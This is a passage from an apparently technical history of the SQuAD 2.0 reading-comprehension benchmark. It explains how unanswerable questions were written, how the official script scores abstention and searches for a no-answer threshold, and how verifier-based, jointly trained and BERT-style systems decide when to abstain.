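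The plausible answers also seem to have worked as intended. When DocQA with ELMo answered an unanswerable question in the development set, 54.9% of its answers exactly matched the span the worker had highlighted. The figure was 48.6% for BiDAF-No-Answer and 46.4% for people. Rajpurkar and colleagues conclude that these spans were effective distractors. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a short paragraph may have only one or two spans of the right type, so any reader who decides to answer is likely to choose the highlighted one. Some of the human "errors" may also have been correct, since the highlighted span may be the real answer if a question was wrongly labeled unanswerable.

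### Habits of the writers

The two requirements made it harder to detect unanswerable questions by counting shared words or looking for a span of the right type, but workers could still leave other clues. The simplest way to make a question unanswerable is to insert a negative, and people rarely write negative questions otherwise. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) found that 85% of the training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, as were 89% of those containing "never", compared with 33% of all training questions. A system could therefore do well on these questions by learning to abstain whenever it found a negative word. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since DocQA with ELMo abstained on 93.7% of the negation questions but only 58.5% of the entity swaps and between 59% and 65% of each other type.

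Asking people to alter existing questions had the advantage that only the changed words could reveal which question was unanswerable. In a pair like the one about Victoria, the paragraph, sentence structure and type of answer are all the same. But altering questions also made them less like those of someone who wants to know something, because the workers had already read the paragraph and were trying to write questions it almost answered.

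Yatskar found that some questions were unlikely to occur to anyone who had not seen the paragraph. About 21% were "entity salad", Yatskar's term for questions that combine names and terms nonsensically, so that no text could answer them. An example is a question about which "infinite hierarchy" implies that a problem is "NQ-complete". Only 16% were requests for information that the paragraph could reasonably have included but did not. In QuAC, a dataset from the same year whose questioners could not see the text, the figure was 71%.

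## How SQuAD 2.0 is scored and the threshold chosen

SQuAD 2.0 kept the original dataset's two scores, EM and F1, and extended them to questions that should be left unanswered. The organisers published the scoring program, so builders could score a system on the development set by the same rules used on the hidden test set. The program can also search for the no-answer threshold that would have given the highest score. The scoring rules determine how much a system gains by abstaining or by guessing.

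### Scoring a single question

Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0*, a lightly adapted public copy of the program, takes one file of questions with reference answers and another with the system's responses. Before comparing two answers, it normalises both by changing them to lower case and removing punctuation, articles and extra spaces, so "The Bald Eagle Protection Act." and "bald eagle protection act" count as identical. Deleting a hyphen joins the words on either side, so "high-risk" becomes "highrisk" and no longer matches "high risk". Such details rarely affect extractive systems, because the system and the crowdworker copy their answers from the same paragraph.

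For an unanswerable question, the only correct response is the empty string. EM and F1 are both 1 if nothing remains of the response after normalisation, and both 0 otherwise. A response such as "unknown" scores 0, just as a wrong name does, but "the" would score 1 because normalisation deletes it. For an answerable question, an empty response scores 0 on both measures. A system cannot abstain by leaving a question out of its file, because the scoring program prints a warning about the missing response and later stops with an error.

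### HasAns and NoAns

The overall score is the average over all questions. The program also reports separate averages for the answerable questions (HasAns) and the unanswerable ones (NoAns). EM and F1 are always equal on an unanswerable question, so NoAns is a single number, the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the system abstained. HasAns has separate EM and F1 values, and a withheld answer counts as 0 in both. A low HasAns score can therefore mean that the system chose the wrong spans or that it withheld correct ones.

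The overall score depends on both averages and on how many questions of each kind there are:

overall = (answerable questions × HasAns + unanswerable questions × NoAns) / all questions.

The development set has almost equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the overall score is about halfway between the HasAns and NoAns scores. For example, *BERT-large finetuned on squad v2* lists F1 scores for a version of BERT of 79.6 on HasAns, 83.5 on NoAns and 81.6 overall.

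On the test set, a system that never answers scores 0 on HasAns, 100 on NoAns and 48.9 overall, which Rajpurkar and colleagues give as the always-abstain baseline. A system that found every answer but never abstained would score 51.1. If DocQA with ELMo had kept its SQuAD 1.1 score of 85.8 on the answerable questions and never abstained, it would have scored about 44 overall, below the always-abstain baseline.

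A system that found every answer but withheld half of its responses at random would score about 50 on HasAns and 50 on NoAns. Abstaining more or less often would raise one score and lower the other, but the expected sum under random abstention cannot exceed 100. A sum well above 100 therefore shows some ability to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. DocQA with ELMo reached about 135 on the development set, with a HasAns F1 of about 64 and a NoAns score of 71.

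HasAns scores are a fair comparison between two systems only when their NoAns scores are similar. *XLNet Fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 Dataset* reports 82.1 F1 on HasAns and 73.4 on NoAns for XLNet-Base, another pretrained model. XLNet-Base scored 2.5 points higher on HasAns than the BERT model, but this does not show that it was better at finding answers, because its abstention rate on unanswerable questions was about 10 percentage points lower. A system that returns more answers will usually get more of the answerable questions right.

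### The default threshold

The program can apply a no-answer threshold itself if it is given a third file with a no-answer score for each question. If a question's score is strictly greater than the threshold, the program grades the question as if the system had returned no answer.

The default threshold is 1.0. The no-answer scores are meant to be probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the program never withholds an answer at this setting. If it is given no file of no-answer scores, it sets every score to 0, which has the same effect. The official command on the dataset's website, Stanford University's *Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, supplies only the questions and the responses, so a system on the leaderboard has to apply its own threshold and write an empty string wherever it abstains.

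The default threshold of 1.0 affects the results when the no-answer scores are not probabilities. Hugging Face's *SQuAD v2 metric*, which packages the program for use in other code, has the same default and does not check that the scores lie between 0 and 1. For the XLNet model, the best threshold was −19.55, which cannot be a probability. The model's overall F1 was 77.7 as scored and 79.2 at the best threshold. The lower figure probably comes from applying the default to raw scores, for which 1.0 has no particular meaning.

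### Searching for the best threshold

To find the best threshold, the program does not need to try every possible number. The result changes only when the threshold passes the no-answer score of some question, so a single pass through the questions is enough:

1. Start with a system that abstains on everything. Its total is the number of unanswerable questions, since it gets 1 point for each.
2. Sort the questions by no-answer score, from lowest to highest.
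3. Go through them in order, letting the system answer one more question each time. If the question is answerable, add the F1 of the system's span. If it is unanswerable, subtract 1, because the system loses the point it had for abstaining.
4. Whenever the total exceeds the best so far, record the new total, and record the no-answer score of the current question as the threshold.
5. At the end, divide the best total by the number of questions and multiply by 100.

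Here is the search on six invented questions. The system's spans for the three answerable ones have F1 scores of 1, 0.75 and 1.

| No-answer score | Question | Change | Total | Overall F1 | HasAns F1 | NoAns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 3 | 50.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | Answerable | +1 | 4 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 0.15 | Answerable | +0.75 | 4.75 | 79.2 | 58.3 | 100 |
| 0.30 | Unanswerable | −1 | 3.75 | 62.5 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
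| 0.40 | Answerable | +1 | 4.75 | 79.2 | 91.7 | 66.7 |
| 0.60 | Unanswerable | −1 | 3.75 | 62.5 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.85 | Unanswerable | −1 | 2.75 | 45.8 | 91.7 | 0 |

Thresholds of 0.15 and 0.40 give the same overall F1 of 79.2. At 0.15, the system abstains on every unanswerable question but withholds a perfect answer. At 0.40, it returns all its good answers and one false one. The program reports 0.15 only because it reaches that threshold first and a tie doesn't replace the earlier result. A user who acts on the answers without checking them might well prefer 0.15, while one who only wants suggestions might prefer 0.40.

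Near ties are normal in a large dataset, though an exact tie like this would be unusual. Around the best threshold, answering the next questions in order gains about as much as it loses, since otherwise moving the threshold would improve the score. Suppose that 600 development questions lie just above the threshold, 316 of them answerable with an average F1 of 0.9, and 284 unanswerable. Answering them all adds 284.4 to the total and subtracts 284. The overall F1 hardly changes, but HasAns rises by 4.8 points and NoAns falls by 4.8. A difference of a few points in NoAns between two systems may therefore be due mostly to where their thresholds were set.

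The threshold search starts from the always-abstain baseline and records only improvements, so the best F1 on the development set cannot be lower than 50.1, even for a useless system. The program runs the search separately for EM and F1, so the best scores for each may require different thresholds. In the example, the span with an F1 of 0.75 has an EM of 0, so the best EM is 66.7 at a threshold of 0.05, while the best F1 requires a threshold of 0.15.

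Ties between no-answer scores can make the reported best score too high. Suppose a dataset has one answerable and one unanswerable question, both with a no-answer score of 0.5, and the system's span for the answerable one is perfect. If the answerable question comes first in the file, the search records a perfect total after answering it and reports a threshold of 0.5. But with that threshold the system would answer both questions and score 50 out of 100. Ties should be rare if a system produces finely graded no-answer scores.

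The threshold search works properly only if the system has supplied a span for every question. It can't replace an empty response with a span, so it can make the system abstain more often but never less. The output for the BERT model gives a best F1 identical to its ordinary F1, and a best threshold of 0.0. This is the likely result when a system writes its own empty strings and gives every question a no-answer score of 0, because the search then has no differences in score to use.

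### Precision–recall curves

Results at a single threshold don't show how the system would perform at others, so the program can also draw precision–recall curves that cover all thresholds. It sorts the questions as before and adds the system's answers one by one. As in Levy and colleagues' tests, precision is the share of returned answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the system gets right. On the F1 curve, a partly correct span earns partial credit equal to its F1.

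In the six-question example, thresholds of 0.15 and 0.40 give the same overall F1 but different points on the precision-recall curve. The first gives a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.58, and the second gives 0.69 and 0.92. The program summarises the curve as a single number, average precision, by multiplying each increase in recall by the precision at that point and adding up the results. The example's average precision is 78.1 out of 100. Unlike the threshold search, this calculation handles ties correctly, because it adds a point to the curve only where a threshold could fall.

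The program draws a curve for EM, one for F1 and an "oracle" curve. The oracle curve counts every span returned for an answerable question as perfect, so it depends only on the order of the no-answer scores. The example has an oracle average precision of 91.7. It falls short of 100 because the unanswerable question at 0.30 comes before the answerable one at 0.40. It would reach 100 only if every answerable question had a lower no-answer score than every unanswerable one.

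The oracle curve is the program's most direct measure of whether a system can recognise missing information, because it does not depend on the choice of threshold or span. The leaderboard could not include it because the official command does not supply no-answer scores. Instead, the leaderboard showed only overall EM and F1, which combine the ability to find answers, the ability to detect their absence and the position of the threshold.

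### When an answer is worth the risk

The scoring rules imply a policy that maximizes a system's expected score. Rajpurkar and colleagues do not state this policy, but it can be derived in a few lines. Let *q* be the probability that the paragraph contains no answer, and let *f* be the expected F1 of the system's best span if there is an answer.

- If the system abstains, it scores 1 when there is no answer and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is *q*.
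- If it returns the span, it scores 0 when there is no answer and *f* on average otherwise, so its expected score is (1 − *q*)*f*.

Returning the span is better when (1 − *q*)*f* > *q*, which rearranges to

*q* < *f* / (1 + *f*).

| Expected F1 if an answer exists | Answer when the probability of no answer is below |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 |

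If a system's span is almost certain to be correct when an answer exists, it should answer whenever the question is more likely than not to be answerable. A system with a weaker span should require a higher probability that the question is answerable, but only because it has less to gain from answering. A wrong span on an answerable question scores 0, the same as abstaining, so answering can lower the score only when the question is unanswerable.

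Guessing therefore still raises the expected score when a question looks answerable. Suppose a system puts the probability of no answer at 0.1, and its best span has a one in five chance of being right if an answer exists and is otherwise completely wrong. Returning the span has an expected score of 0.18, and abstaining has an expected score of 0.10. To maximize its score, the system should return the span, even though 82% of such responses would be wrong. Most people relying on the answers would prefer it to abstain. A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice, and some later tests state such a penalty in the question itself.

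This limits what the scores can show about a system's ability to detect when it doesn't know an answer. A system may fail to answer because the paragraph lacks the information, or because it cannot work out the answer from information that is there. SQuAD 2.0 gives credit for abstaining only in the first case. A system that abstained whenever it was unsure would lose points on answerable questions where a guess might have earned some credit.

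The rule also shows a weakness of using one threshold on *q* for all questions, since questions with the same *q* then get the same decision even when their values of *f* call for different ones. If *q* is 0.4, abstaining has an expected score of 0.40. Answering has an expected score of 0.54 when *f* is 0.9, but only 0.30 when *f* is 0.5.

Comparing the no-answer probability with that of the best span, as Clark and Gardner's network allowed, avoids this problem. In their joint softmax, a span's probability combines the chance that an answer exists with the chance that this span is the right one. If the probabilities were accurate, choosing the more probable option would give the highest expected EM with no tuning. Maximising expected F1 would mean answering slightly more often, since a partly correct span gets partial credit.

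### Why tuning the threshold helps

Rajpurkar and colleagues found that their tuned thresholds worked slightly better than choosing the most probable option. They suggest this may be because the share of unanswerable questions differs between training and testing. They do not calculate the size of this effect, but their question counts allow a rough estimate.

In the training set, the odds that a randomly chosen question is unanswerable are 0.50 to 1. In the development set, they are 1.00 to 1, twice as high. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular question is unanswerable are the product of two numbers:

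odds of no answer = (how much more common such a question is among unanswerable questions than among answerable ones) × (odds for the whole dataset).

If the training and development sets contain the same kinds of answerable and unanswerable questions, only the ratio of unanswerable to answerable questions differs between them. Each question's odds of being unanswerable are then twice as high in the development set as in the training set.

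A model calibrated to the training data gives probabilities that match the frequencies there. With an *f* of 0.9, the payoff rule is to abstain when the odds of no answer exceed 0.9, which is a probability of 0.47. On development questions, the true odds are twice the odds this model gives, so they exceed 0.9 when the model's odds exceed 0.45. The model should therefore abstain when its no-answer probability exceeds 0.45 / 1.45, or 0.31, rather than 0.47.

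For instance, the model might give a development question a no-answer probability of 0.40. This is below the threshold of 0.47, so the model would answer. But the odds of no answer should be 1.33 rather than 0.67, which makes the true probability 0.57. Answering has an expected score of 0.39, compared with 0.57 for abstaining.

The correction affects only questions with a no-answer probability between 0.31 and 0.47. If a system gives most questions a probability close to 0 or 1, few fall in this range, which would explain why tuning helped only slightly. The assumptions are also idealised, because neural networks are often badly calibrated and the two sets differ in more than their proportions of unanswerable questions, since many training articles had none. The threshold search corrects for all these differences together, so it does not measure how much each contributed.

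A threshold tuned in this way suits only data with a similar mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. For the test set, where the odds are 0.96 to 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.32, close to the development threshold of 0.31. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, however, the same model should answer up to a no-answer probability of 0.80, and a system that kept the threshold of 0.31 would withhold many good answers.

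Tuning the threshold also doesn't change how the questions rank by no-answer score. In the six-question example, no threshold lets the system answer the question at 0.40 while abstaining on the one at 0.30. Improving on 79.2 without better spans requires better no-answer scores.

### Development scores and test scores

The search for the best F1 uses the correct labels of the questions being scored, so it gives the highest F1 the system could have reached on those questions with hindsight. A score on the hidden test set means something different, because the builder has to fix the threshold before submitting the system.

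Rajpurkar and colleagues applied each of their three systems' best development threshold to both the development and test sets. All three systems scored 0.5 to 2.5 points lower on the test set, while people scored slightly higher. The choice of threshold probably explains only a small part of the drop, because a threshold is one number and the 11,873 development questions are enough to determine it fairly well. The two sets also cover different articles, and builders normally use the development set to choose other settings too.

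The two kinds of score are easy to confuse because programs and reports often call both F1. TensorFlow's version of XLNet's evaluation, *official/legacy/xlnet/run_squad.py*, returns the best F1 from the search but documents it as "F1 score". The results page for the XLNet model compares the best F1, 79.2, rather than the 77.7 from ordinary scoring, with the 81.3 in XLNet's paper. The comparison is fair if the paper's figure also comes from a search. Neither number should be compared with a test score from the leaderboard, where the search was not available.

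### The search revised for XLNet

XLNet's file *squad_utils.py* contains both the official program's threshold search and a modified version of it. The code that finds the threshold is identical in both. The modified version also outputs has_ans_exact and has_ans_f1, the average EM and F1 of the system's spans on answerable questions before any threshold is applied.

These scores differ from the HasAns scores, despite the similar names. In the six-question example, the three answerable questions have spans with F1 scores of 1, 0.75 and 1, so the program reports has_ans_f1 as 0.917, or 91.7 on the 100-point scale used for HasAns. At the threshold of 0.15 found by the search, HasAns F1 is 58.3. It is 33.3 points lower because the system withholds a perfect answer whose no-answer score is 0.40. A builder who saw only the HasAns score might try to improve the system's choice of spans, although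 its no-answer scores are the larger problem.

The new outputs have this meaning only when the system supplies a span for every question, as XLNet's own code did. According to a comment in *squad_metrics.py*, a later adaptation for a widely used library of pretrained models, the XLNet routine always returns the best span and leaves the threshold to the evaluation program. The BERT routine in the same file applies a preset threshold first and writes an empty string when it withholds an answer. Any answers it withheld would count as zeros in has_ans_f1, so the measure would again depend on both which span the system chose and whether it returned that span.

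The modified program also removes any question without a response before computing the scores, whereas the official program stops with an error. This makes it easy to test a system on part of the development set, but questions the system skips do not affect its score, even if they are answerable.

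## Checking the answer before giving it: the systems of 2018

The three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested on SQuAD 2.0 decided whether to abstain by using the same scores that chose the span. In the summer of 2018, several groups tried giving that decision to a separate part of the system. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, used two networks and trained them separately:

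1. The reader proposes a span for every question, together with a no-answer probability.
2. The verifier compares the question with the sentence that contains the span and produces a second no-answer probability.
3. The system averages the two probabilities and abstains if the average exceeds a threshold tuned on the development set.

In *I Know There Is No Answer*, Tan, Wei and colleagues (2018) had also presented a system that extracts an answer and then validates it. Their system was for SQuAD questions paired with retrieved passages that might not contain the answer, while Hu and colleagues' system had to handle questions that people had written to look answerable.

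### A conflict inside the softmax

The reader started from Clark and Gardner's joint loss, which puts the no-answer score *z* and the scores of all the spans into one softmax. The probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises a span's probability lowers the probability of no answer. Suppose one span scores so far above the others that we can ignore them. If its start and end scores add up to 4 and *z* is also 4, the span and no answer each have a probability of 0.5. If the span's total rises to 7, perhaps because it is of the right type and next to words from the question, the no-answer probability falls to 0.05, even though *z* is still 4.

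In theory, training corrects this, because the joint loss is high whenever a span scores higher than *z* on an unanswerable question. Hu and colleagues suspected that in practice the two tasks interfered with each other, since readers were often too confident in their spans. The verifier also needs a candidate answer for every question, but the joint loss doesn't train the reader to choose a span when none is right.

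### Two added losses

To train the reader to propose candidates, Hu and colleagues gave it a second pair of start and end scores, s′ and g′, from an output layer with its own weights. The independent span loss applies only to these:

span loss = −log [ exp(s′ₖ + g′ₘ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(s′ᵢ + g′ⱼ) ].

For an answerable question, *k* and *m* are the first and last words of the true answer. For an unanswerable one, they mark the plausible answer that the crowdworker highlighted, so the target for the question about the 1937 treaty is "Bald Eagle Protection Act". The score *z* does not appear in this loss. To choose its candidate, the reader averages the span probabilities from the two pairs of scores. (The paper prints the exponents as products, as Clark and Gardner's 2017 version did, but sums are presumably what it means.)

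The independent no-answer loss uses *z* alone:

no-answer loss = −(1 − δ) log σ(z) − δ log(1 − σ(z)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

As before, δ is 1 if the paragraph contains an answer and 0 otherwise. A *z* of 4 gives a σ(z) of 0.98 regardless of the span scores. Training now pushes *z* above 0 for unanswerable questions and below 0 for answerable ones, which also stops the drift that the joint loss allows.

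The full loss is the joint loss, plus 0.3 times the span loss, plus the no-answer loss. Hu and colleagues chose these weights based on results on the development set. They also trained versions of the reader without one or both of the added losses and compared them on the same set. Accuracy here is the share of all questions on which the reader correctly decided whether to answer.

| Reader alone | F1 | Accuracy | F1 with ELMo | Accuracy with ELMo |
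|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss only | 67.5 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 75.3 |
| Joint and span loss | 66.1 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 75.1 |
| Joint and no-answer loss | 68.6 | 72.8 | 73.5 | 76.7 |
| All three | 69.1 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 77.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the no-answer loss. Adding only the span loss made the reader worse, possibly because the two output layers share most of the network, and training it to find plausible answers raises the scores of the same spans that *z* has to exceed. Hu and colleagues take the drop without the no-answer loss as evidence of the conflict. The results fit that explanation, but an extra loss on answerability also gives the decision about whether to answer more weight in training, which could help even without a conflict.

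### The verifier

Hu and colleagues observed that whether a question is unanswerable often depends on a few words. For example, a question about what led to the decline of rainforests conflicts with a sentence saying that the extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread, and the rest of the paragraph is only a distraction. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the verifier just the question, the candidate answer and the sentence containing that answer, whereas Tan and colleagues' system had compared the question with the whole passage.

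They tried three designs:

- One used GPT, a network from OpenAI that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. It reads the sentence, the question and the candidate as one sequence and computes the probability from its representation of the last word.
- Another matches each word of the sentence with related words in the question, and the other way round, then compares the matched pairs.
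- A hybrid joins the outputs of these two networks and makes one decision from both.

On their own, they were right about answerability 74.5%, 74.6% and 76.2% of the time.

The verifier was trained on the true answer for each answerable question and the plausible answer for each unanswerable one. Its training included no wrong spans for answerable questions, so it learned to predict whether a question has an answer more than whether a particular span is right. This has little effect on SQuAD scores, because a completely wrong span on an answerable question scores 0, the same as abstaining.

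The verifier can also miss evidence because it sees only one sentence. For the question about when Union forces left Jacksonville "for good", the Battle of Olustee is a plausible but wrong answer. The sentence naming the battle says that they left, but their return is mentioned in a later sentence, which the verifier does not receive. The reader's no-answer probability is based on the whole paragraph, which is one reason to average it with the verifier's. If the reader gave a no-answer probability of 0.8 and the verifier 0.3, the average would be 0.55, and the system would still abstain at a threshold of 0.5.

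Without ELMo, adding the hybrid verifier raised development F1 from 69.1 to 71.5 and accuracy from 73.1 to 77.1. With ELMo, it raised F1 from 73.7 to 74.8 and accuracy from 77.0 to 78.6. The F1 gain was larger for DocQA, a weaker reader, which rose from 64.8 to 69.2. On the hidden test set, the best system scored 71.7 EM and 74.2 F1, compared with 66.3 F1 for DocQA with ELMo. Alibaba's SLQA+, which Stanford's leaderboard lists in the same month, had a slightly higher F1 of 74.4 but a lower EM.

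These gains may have come from something other than checking the proposed answer. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained networks usually reduces errors, even when both do the same job, and the GPT part added knowledge from its earlier training. Comparing the verifier with a second reader would have been a fairer test, but Hu and colleagues do not report doing so. The division of labour is still in use. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), one language model proposes an answer about images and text, and another approves it, asks for a revision or abstains.

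### The official scores behind the error table

Hu and colleagues sorted every development question into one of five outcomes. For their best system, the shares were:

| Outcome | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Answerable, correct span returned | 32.5% |
| Answerable, wrong span returned | 6.5% |
| Answerable, but the system abstained | 10.9% |
| Unanswerable, and the system abstained | 39.8% |
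| Unanswerable, but the system answered | 10.3% |

The correct outcomes add up to 72.3%, which is the system's overall EM, so "correct" must mean an exact match. That lets us calculate the official scores for each type of question. Answerable questions make up 49.9% of the total, so HasAns EM is 32.5 / 49.9, or 65.1. The NoAns score is 39.8 / 50.1, or 79.4. Unanswerable questions contribute 39.8 points of the overall F1 of 74.8, which leaves 35.0 for the answerable ones, so HasAns F1 is 35.0 / 49.9, or 70.1.

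The same calculation works for the other systems in the error table. Rounding in the published figures makes the results uncertain by about 0.2.

| System | HasAns EM | HasAns F1 | NoAns | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, joint loss only | 55.6 | 60.4 | 74.6 | 67.5 |
| Reader, all three losses | 54.1 | 58.5 | 79.6 | 69.1 |
| Reader and verifier | 60.6 | 66.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Reader with ELMo, joint loss only | 63.1 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 71.9 |
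| Reader with ELMo, all three losses | 62.5 | 67.1 | 80.2 | 73.7 |
| Reader with ELMo, and verifier | 65.1 | 70.1 | 79.4 | 74.8 |

With the added losses, the reader abstained on more of the unanswerable questions but did slightly worse on the answerable ones. The verifier had the opposite effect. Without ELMo, it raised HasAns F1 by 8 points and lowered NoAns by 3. Hu and colleagues conclude that the verifier is better at recognising answerable questions than unanswerable ones. But they tuned each system's threshold separately, and a slightly lower threshold would have raised NoAns and given up some of the HasAns gain. It is more certain that the gain was larger than the loss. The precision–recall curves support this for the version with ELMo, where the verifier raised precision at every recall below 80.

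The paper's own "HasAns" column lists 79.4 EM and 86.8 F1 for the reader with ELMo, far above the 62.5 and 67.1 in the table. These cannot be official HasAns scores, because F1 can exceed EM only on answerable questions. Those are half of the total, so a gap of 7.4 points on them would produce an overall gap of 3.7, and the actual gap was 2.3. The column appears to show how well the reader does when it has to answer every answerable question. The underlying reader scored almost the same on SQuAD 1.1, with 78.9 EM and 86.3 F1, in *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017), which introduced it.

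Another column, "NoAns ACC", is the accuracy given above, measured over all questions and not only the unanswerable ones. In the error table, the best system made the right decision on 32.5 + 6.5 + 39.8 = 78.8% of questions, close to the reported 78.6%. The difference is probably due to the threshold, which Hu and colleagues fixed at 0.5 for this measure. A reader who mistook the column for the official NoAns score would conclude that the verifier raised the rate of abstention on unanswerable questions from 73.1% to 77.1%, but that rate fell from about 80% to 76%.

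The forced-answer scores help identify what held the best system back. Because the verifier never changes the reader's span, the system had an exactly correct span for 79.4% of the answerable questions, or 39.6% of all questions. It returned that span for 32.5% of all questions and withheld it for the other 7.1%. In about two thirds of its abstentions on answerable questions, it withheld a correct answer. Perfect decisions about when to answer would have raised its EM from 72.3 to 89.7 with the same spans, while a perfect span every time it answered would have raised it only to 78.8 with the same decisions. This supports Hu and colleagues' view that the main difficulty was detecting missing answers, not finding answers that were there.

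### Questions that remained hard

Hu and colleagues also read 50 unanswerable questions that their best system had answered and sorted them into Rajpurkar and colleagues' categories. None were negations and only four were antonyms, although these two categories make up 29% of unanswerable questions. Impossible conditions and other neutral cases accounted for 46% of the errors, compared with 28% of unanswerable questions.

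Since the system answered about 21% of all unanswerable questions, these shares imply that it answered roughly 8% of the antonym questions and a third of the impossible conditions and other neutral cases. Both samples are small, so the estimates are rough. Hu and colleagues suggest that negations and antonyms are easier because a single word can show that the question is unanswerable. For negations, a system may not need to compare that word with the passage, since most training questions containing "never" were unanswerable. Success on antonyms is better evidence that a system makes the comparison, because "decline" makes a question unanswerable only if the passage describes growth. No word in "Who discovered Y. pestis?" conflicts with the passage, so the system has to detect that a statement about what the bacterium caused does not identify its discoverer.

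### One network for both tasks

Other groups trained a single network to find spans and judge answerability. In *Stochastic Answer Networks for SQuAD 2.0*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) extended a reader called SAN that could already abstain by selecting the word "NULL", which they placed at the end of the passage. They added a small classifier that used the same lower layers to predict whether the question was unanswerable. Training the two together raised development F1 from 70.7 to 72.2 without using the classifier's prediction, and using it added another 0.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from the extra loss's effect on the shared layers, which is consistent with the gain from Hu and colleagues' no-answer loss.

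Sun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *U-Net*, objected that a separate verifier has to relearn how to understand language. Their network processes the question and passage as one sequence, with an extra element, the universal node, between them. The node is the target when there is no answer, and it also supplies information to a built-in verifier. Another output layer learns to find plausible answers during training and is discarded afterwards. U-Net scored 72.6 F1 on the test set. On the development set, F1 fell by 5.5 points without the verifier, 2.6 without the node and 1.1 without the plausible answers.

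U-Net's verifier judged answerability correctly 80.2% of the time when it was trained together with the span-finding layers, but only 67.1% when it was trained alone. Learning to find spans evidently taught the network much of what it needed to judge answerability. Joint training did not improve span finding, since forced-answer F1 was 84.8 with joint training and 85.1 when the network learned only to find spans. Sharing a network can therefore help even if, as Hu and colleagues argued, the two tasks interfere when they share a softmax.

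Sun and colleagues also raised the verifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, because the share of unanswerable questions differed between the training and test data. They describe the verifier's output as the probability that a question is unanswerable, but their loss formula makes it the probability that the question is answerable. Their remark that a threshold of 0 lets the system answer every question also fits the formula. If the formula is right, U-Net abstained when the probability of no answer exceeded 0.3. The odds of no answer are twice as high in the development set as in the training set, so a probability of 0.5 on the development set corresponds to 0.33 on the training set, which is close to U-Net's 0.3. As in Rajpurkar and colleagues' tests, the adjustment improved F1 only slightly.

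### A comparison on news articles

Kundu and Ng (2018), in *A Nil-Aware Answer Extraction Framework for Question Answering*, compared several ways of abstaining on NewsQA, where about 14% of the test questions had no answer. With their own reader, AMANDA, the results were:

| Method | Overall F1 |
|---|---|
| Never abstain | 55.1 |
| Abstain when the best span's probability is low | 52.5 |
| Best separate detector, run before the reader | 58.7 |
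| No-answer score inside the reader | 61.5 |

The threshold on span probability did worse than never abstaining. The reader had trained only on answerable questions, and 76% of its abstentions were on questions that had an answer. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Kundu and Ng chose the threshold that best detected unanswerable questions, not the one that maximised overall F1. Still, the result confirms that the probability of a span does not reliably show whether the passage contains an answer.

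Their no-answer score is based on splitting the evidence for each passage word into relevant and irrelevant parts. The network represents the evidence as a list of numbers, *y*, and the word's relation to the question as another, *s*. The relevant part of *y* points in the same direction as *s*, and the irrelevant part is at right angles to it. If *y* is (3, 4) and *s* is (2, 0), the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). But in the version that scored highest, the printed formula multiplies both parts by the same weights and adds the results, which is equivalent to multiplying *y* by those weights without splitting it. If the program follows the formula, the improvement must come from something else, most likely training on unanswerable questions with a no-answer score computed from the passage.

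## Pretrained models reach the human score (2018–2021)

At the end of August 2018, the best F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard was 74.4, about 15 points below the human score of 89.5. Less than seven months later, a system passed the human score. Most of the improvement came from pretraining, in which a network learns from a large amount of ordinary text before training on SQuAD. Some earlier systems had used the pretrained models ELMo or GPT as components, but in BERT, which Google released that autumn, the pretrained network was almost the whole system.

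Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They trained it to predict 15% of the words, most of them hidden, from the text on both sides, and to predict whether one piece of text had followed another in the original document. To adapt BERT to SQuAD 2.0, they added only two vectors and trained these together with the rest of the network for two passes through the questions.

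### The null span

BERT reads the question and the passage as one sequence, with a special marker at the front. For each word *i*, it computes a list of numbers, Tᵢ, that depends on the whole sequence, and a similar list, C, for the marker. The two added lists, S and E, turn these into scores. The start score of word *i* is S·Tᵢ and its end score is E·Tᵢ, where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the products. A span from word *i* to word *j* scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ.

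When a question is unanswerable, training treats the marker as both the correct start and the correct end. The marker by itself is therefore a "null span", and its score is

s_null = S·C + E·C.

BERT returns its best non-null span only if that span scores more than s_null + τ, where τ is the no-answer threshold. Devlin and colleagues chose the τ that gave the highest F1 on the development set.

The marker resembles the imaginary extra word that Levy and colleagues added to BiDAF, since it is scored against the real words as both a possible start and a possible end of the answer. But their word had the same score for every question, whereas C depends on the question and the passage. In this respect the null score is closer to Clark and Gardner's *z*, although BERT computes it without extra layers.

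In an example with invented scores for the question about the name of the 1937 treaty, "Bald Eagle Protection Act" has a start score of 4.0 and an end score of 3.5, for a total of 7.5. The marker has a start score of 3.2 and an end score of 2.8, so s_null is 6.0.

| τ | Score the span must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | Returns "Bald Eagle Protection Act" |
| 2 | 8.0 | Abstains |

The probabilities of the span and the null span have the same softmax denominators, so a lead of 1.5 makes the span exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as probable as no answer. With τ at 0, BERT outputs the more probable of the two. With τ at 2, a span has to be at least 7.4 times as probable. The higher threshold gives the right result here, but it would also withhold a correct answer with the same lead.

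The best τ for BERT is typically between 1 and 5. A well-calibrated model would need a τ of only ln 2, or about 0.7, because the odds that a question is unanswerable are twice as high in the development set as in the training set. The larger values suggest that BERT is also too confident in its spans.

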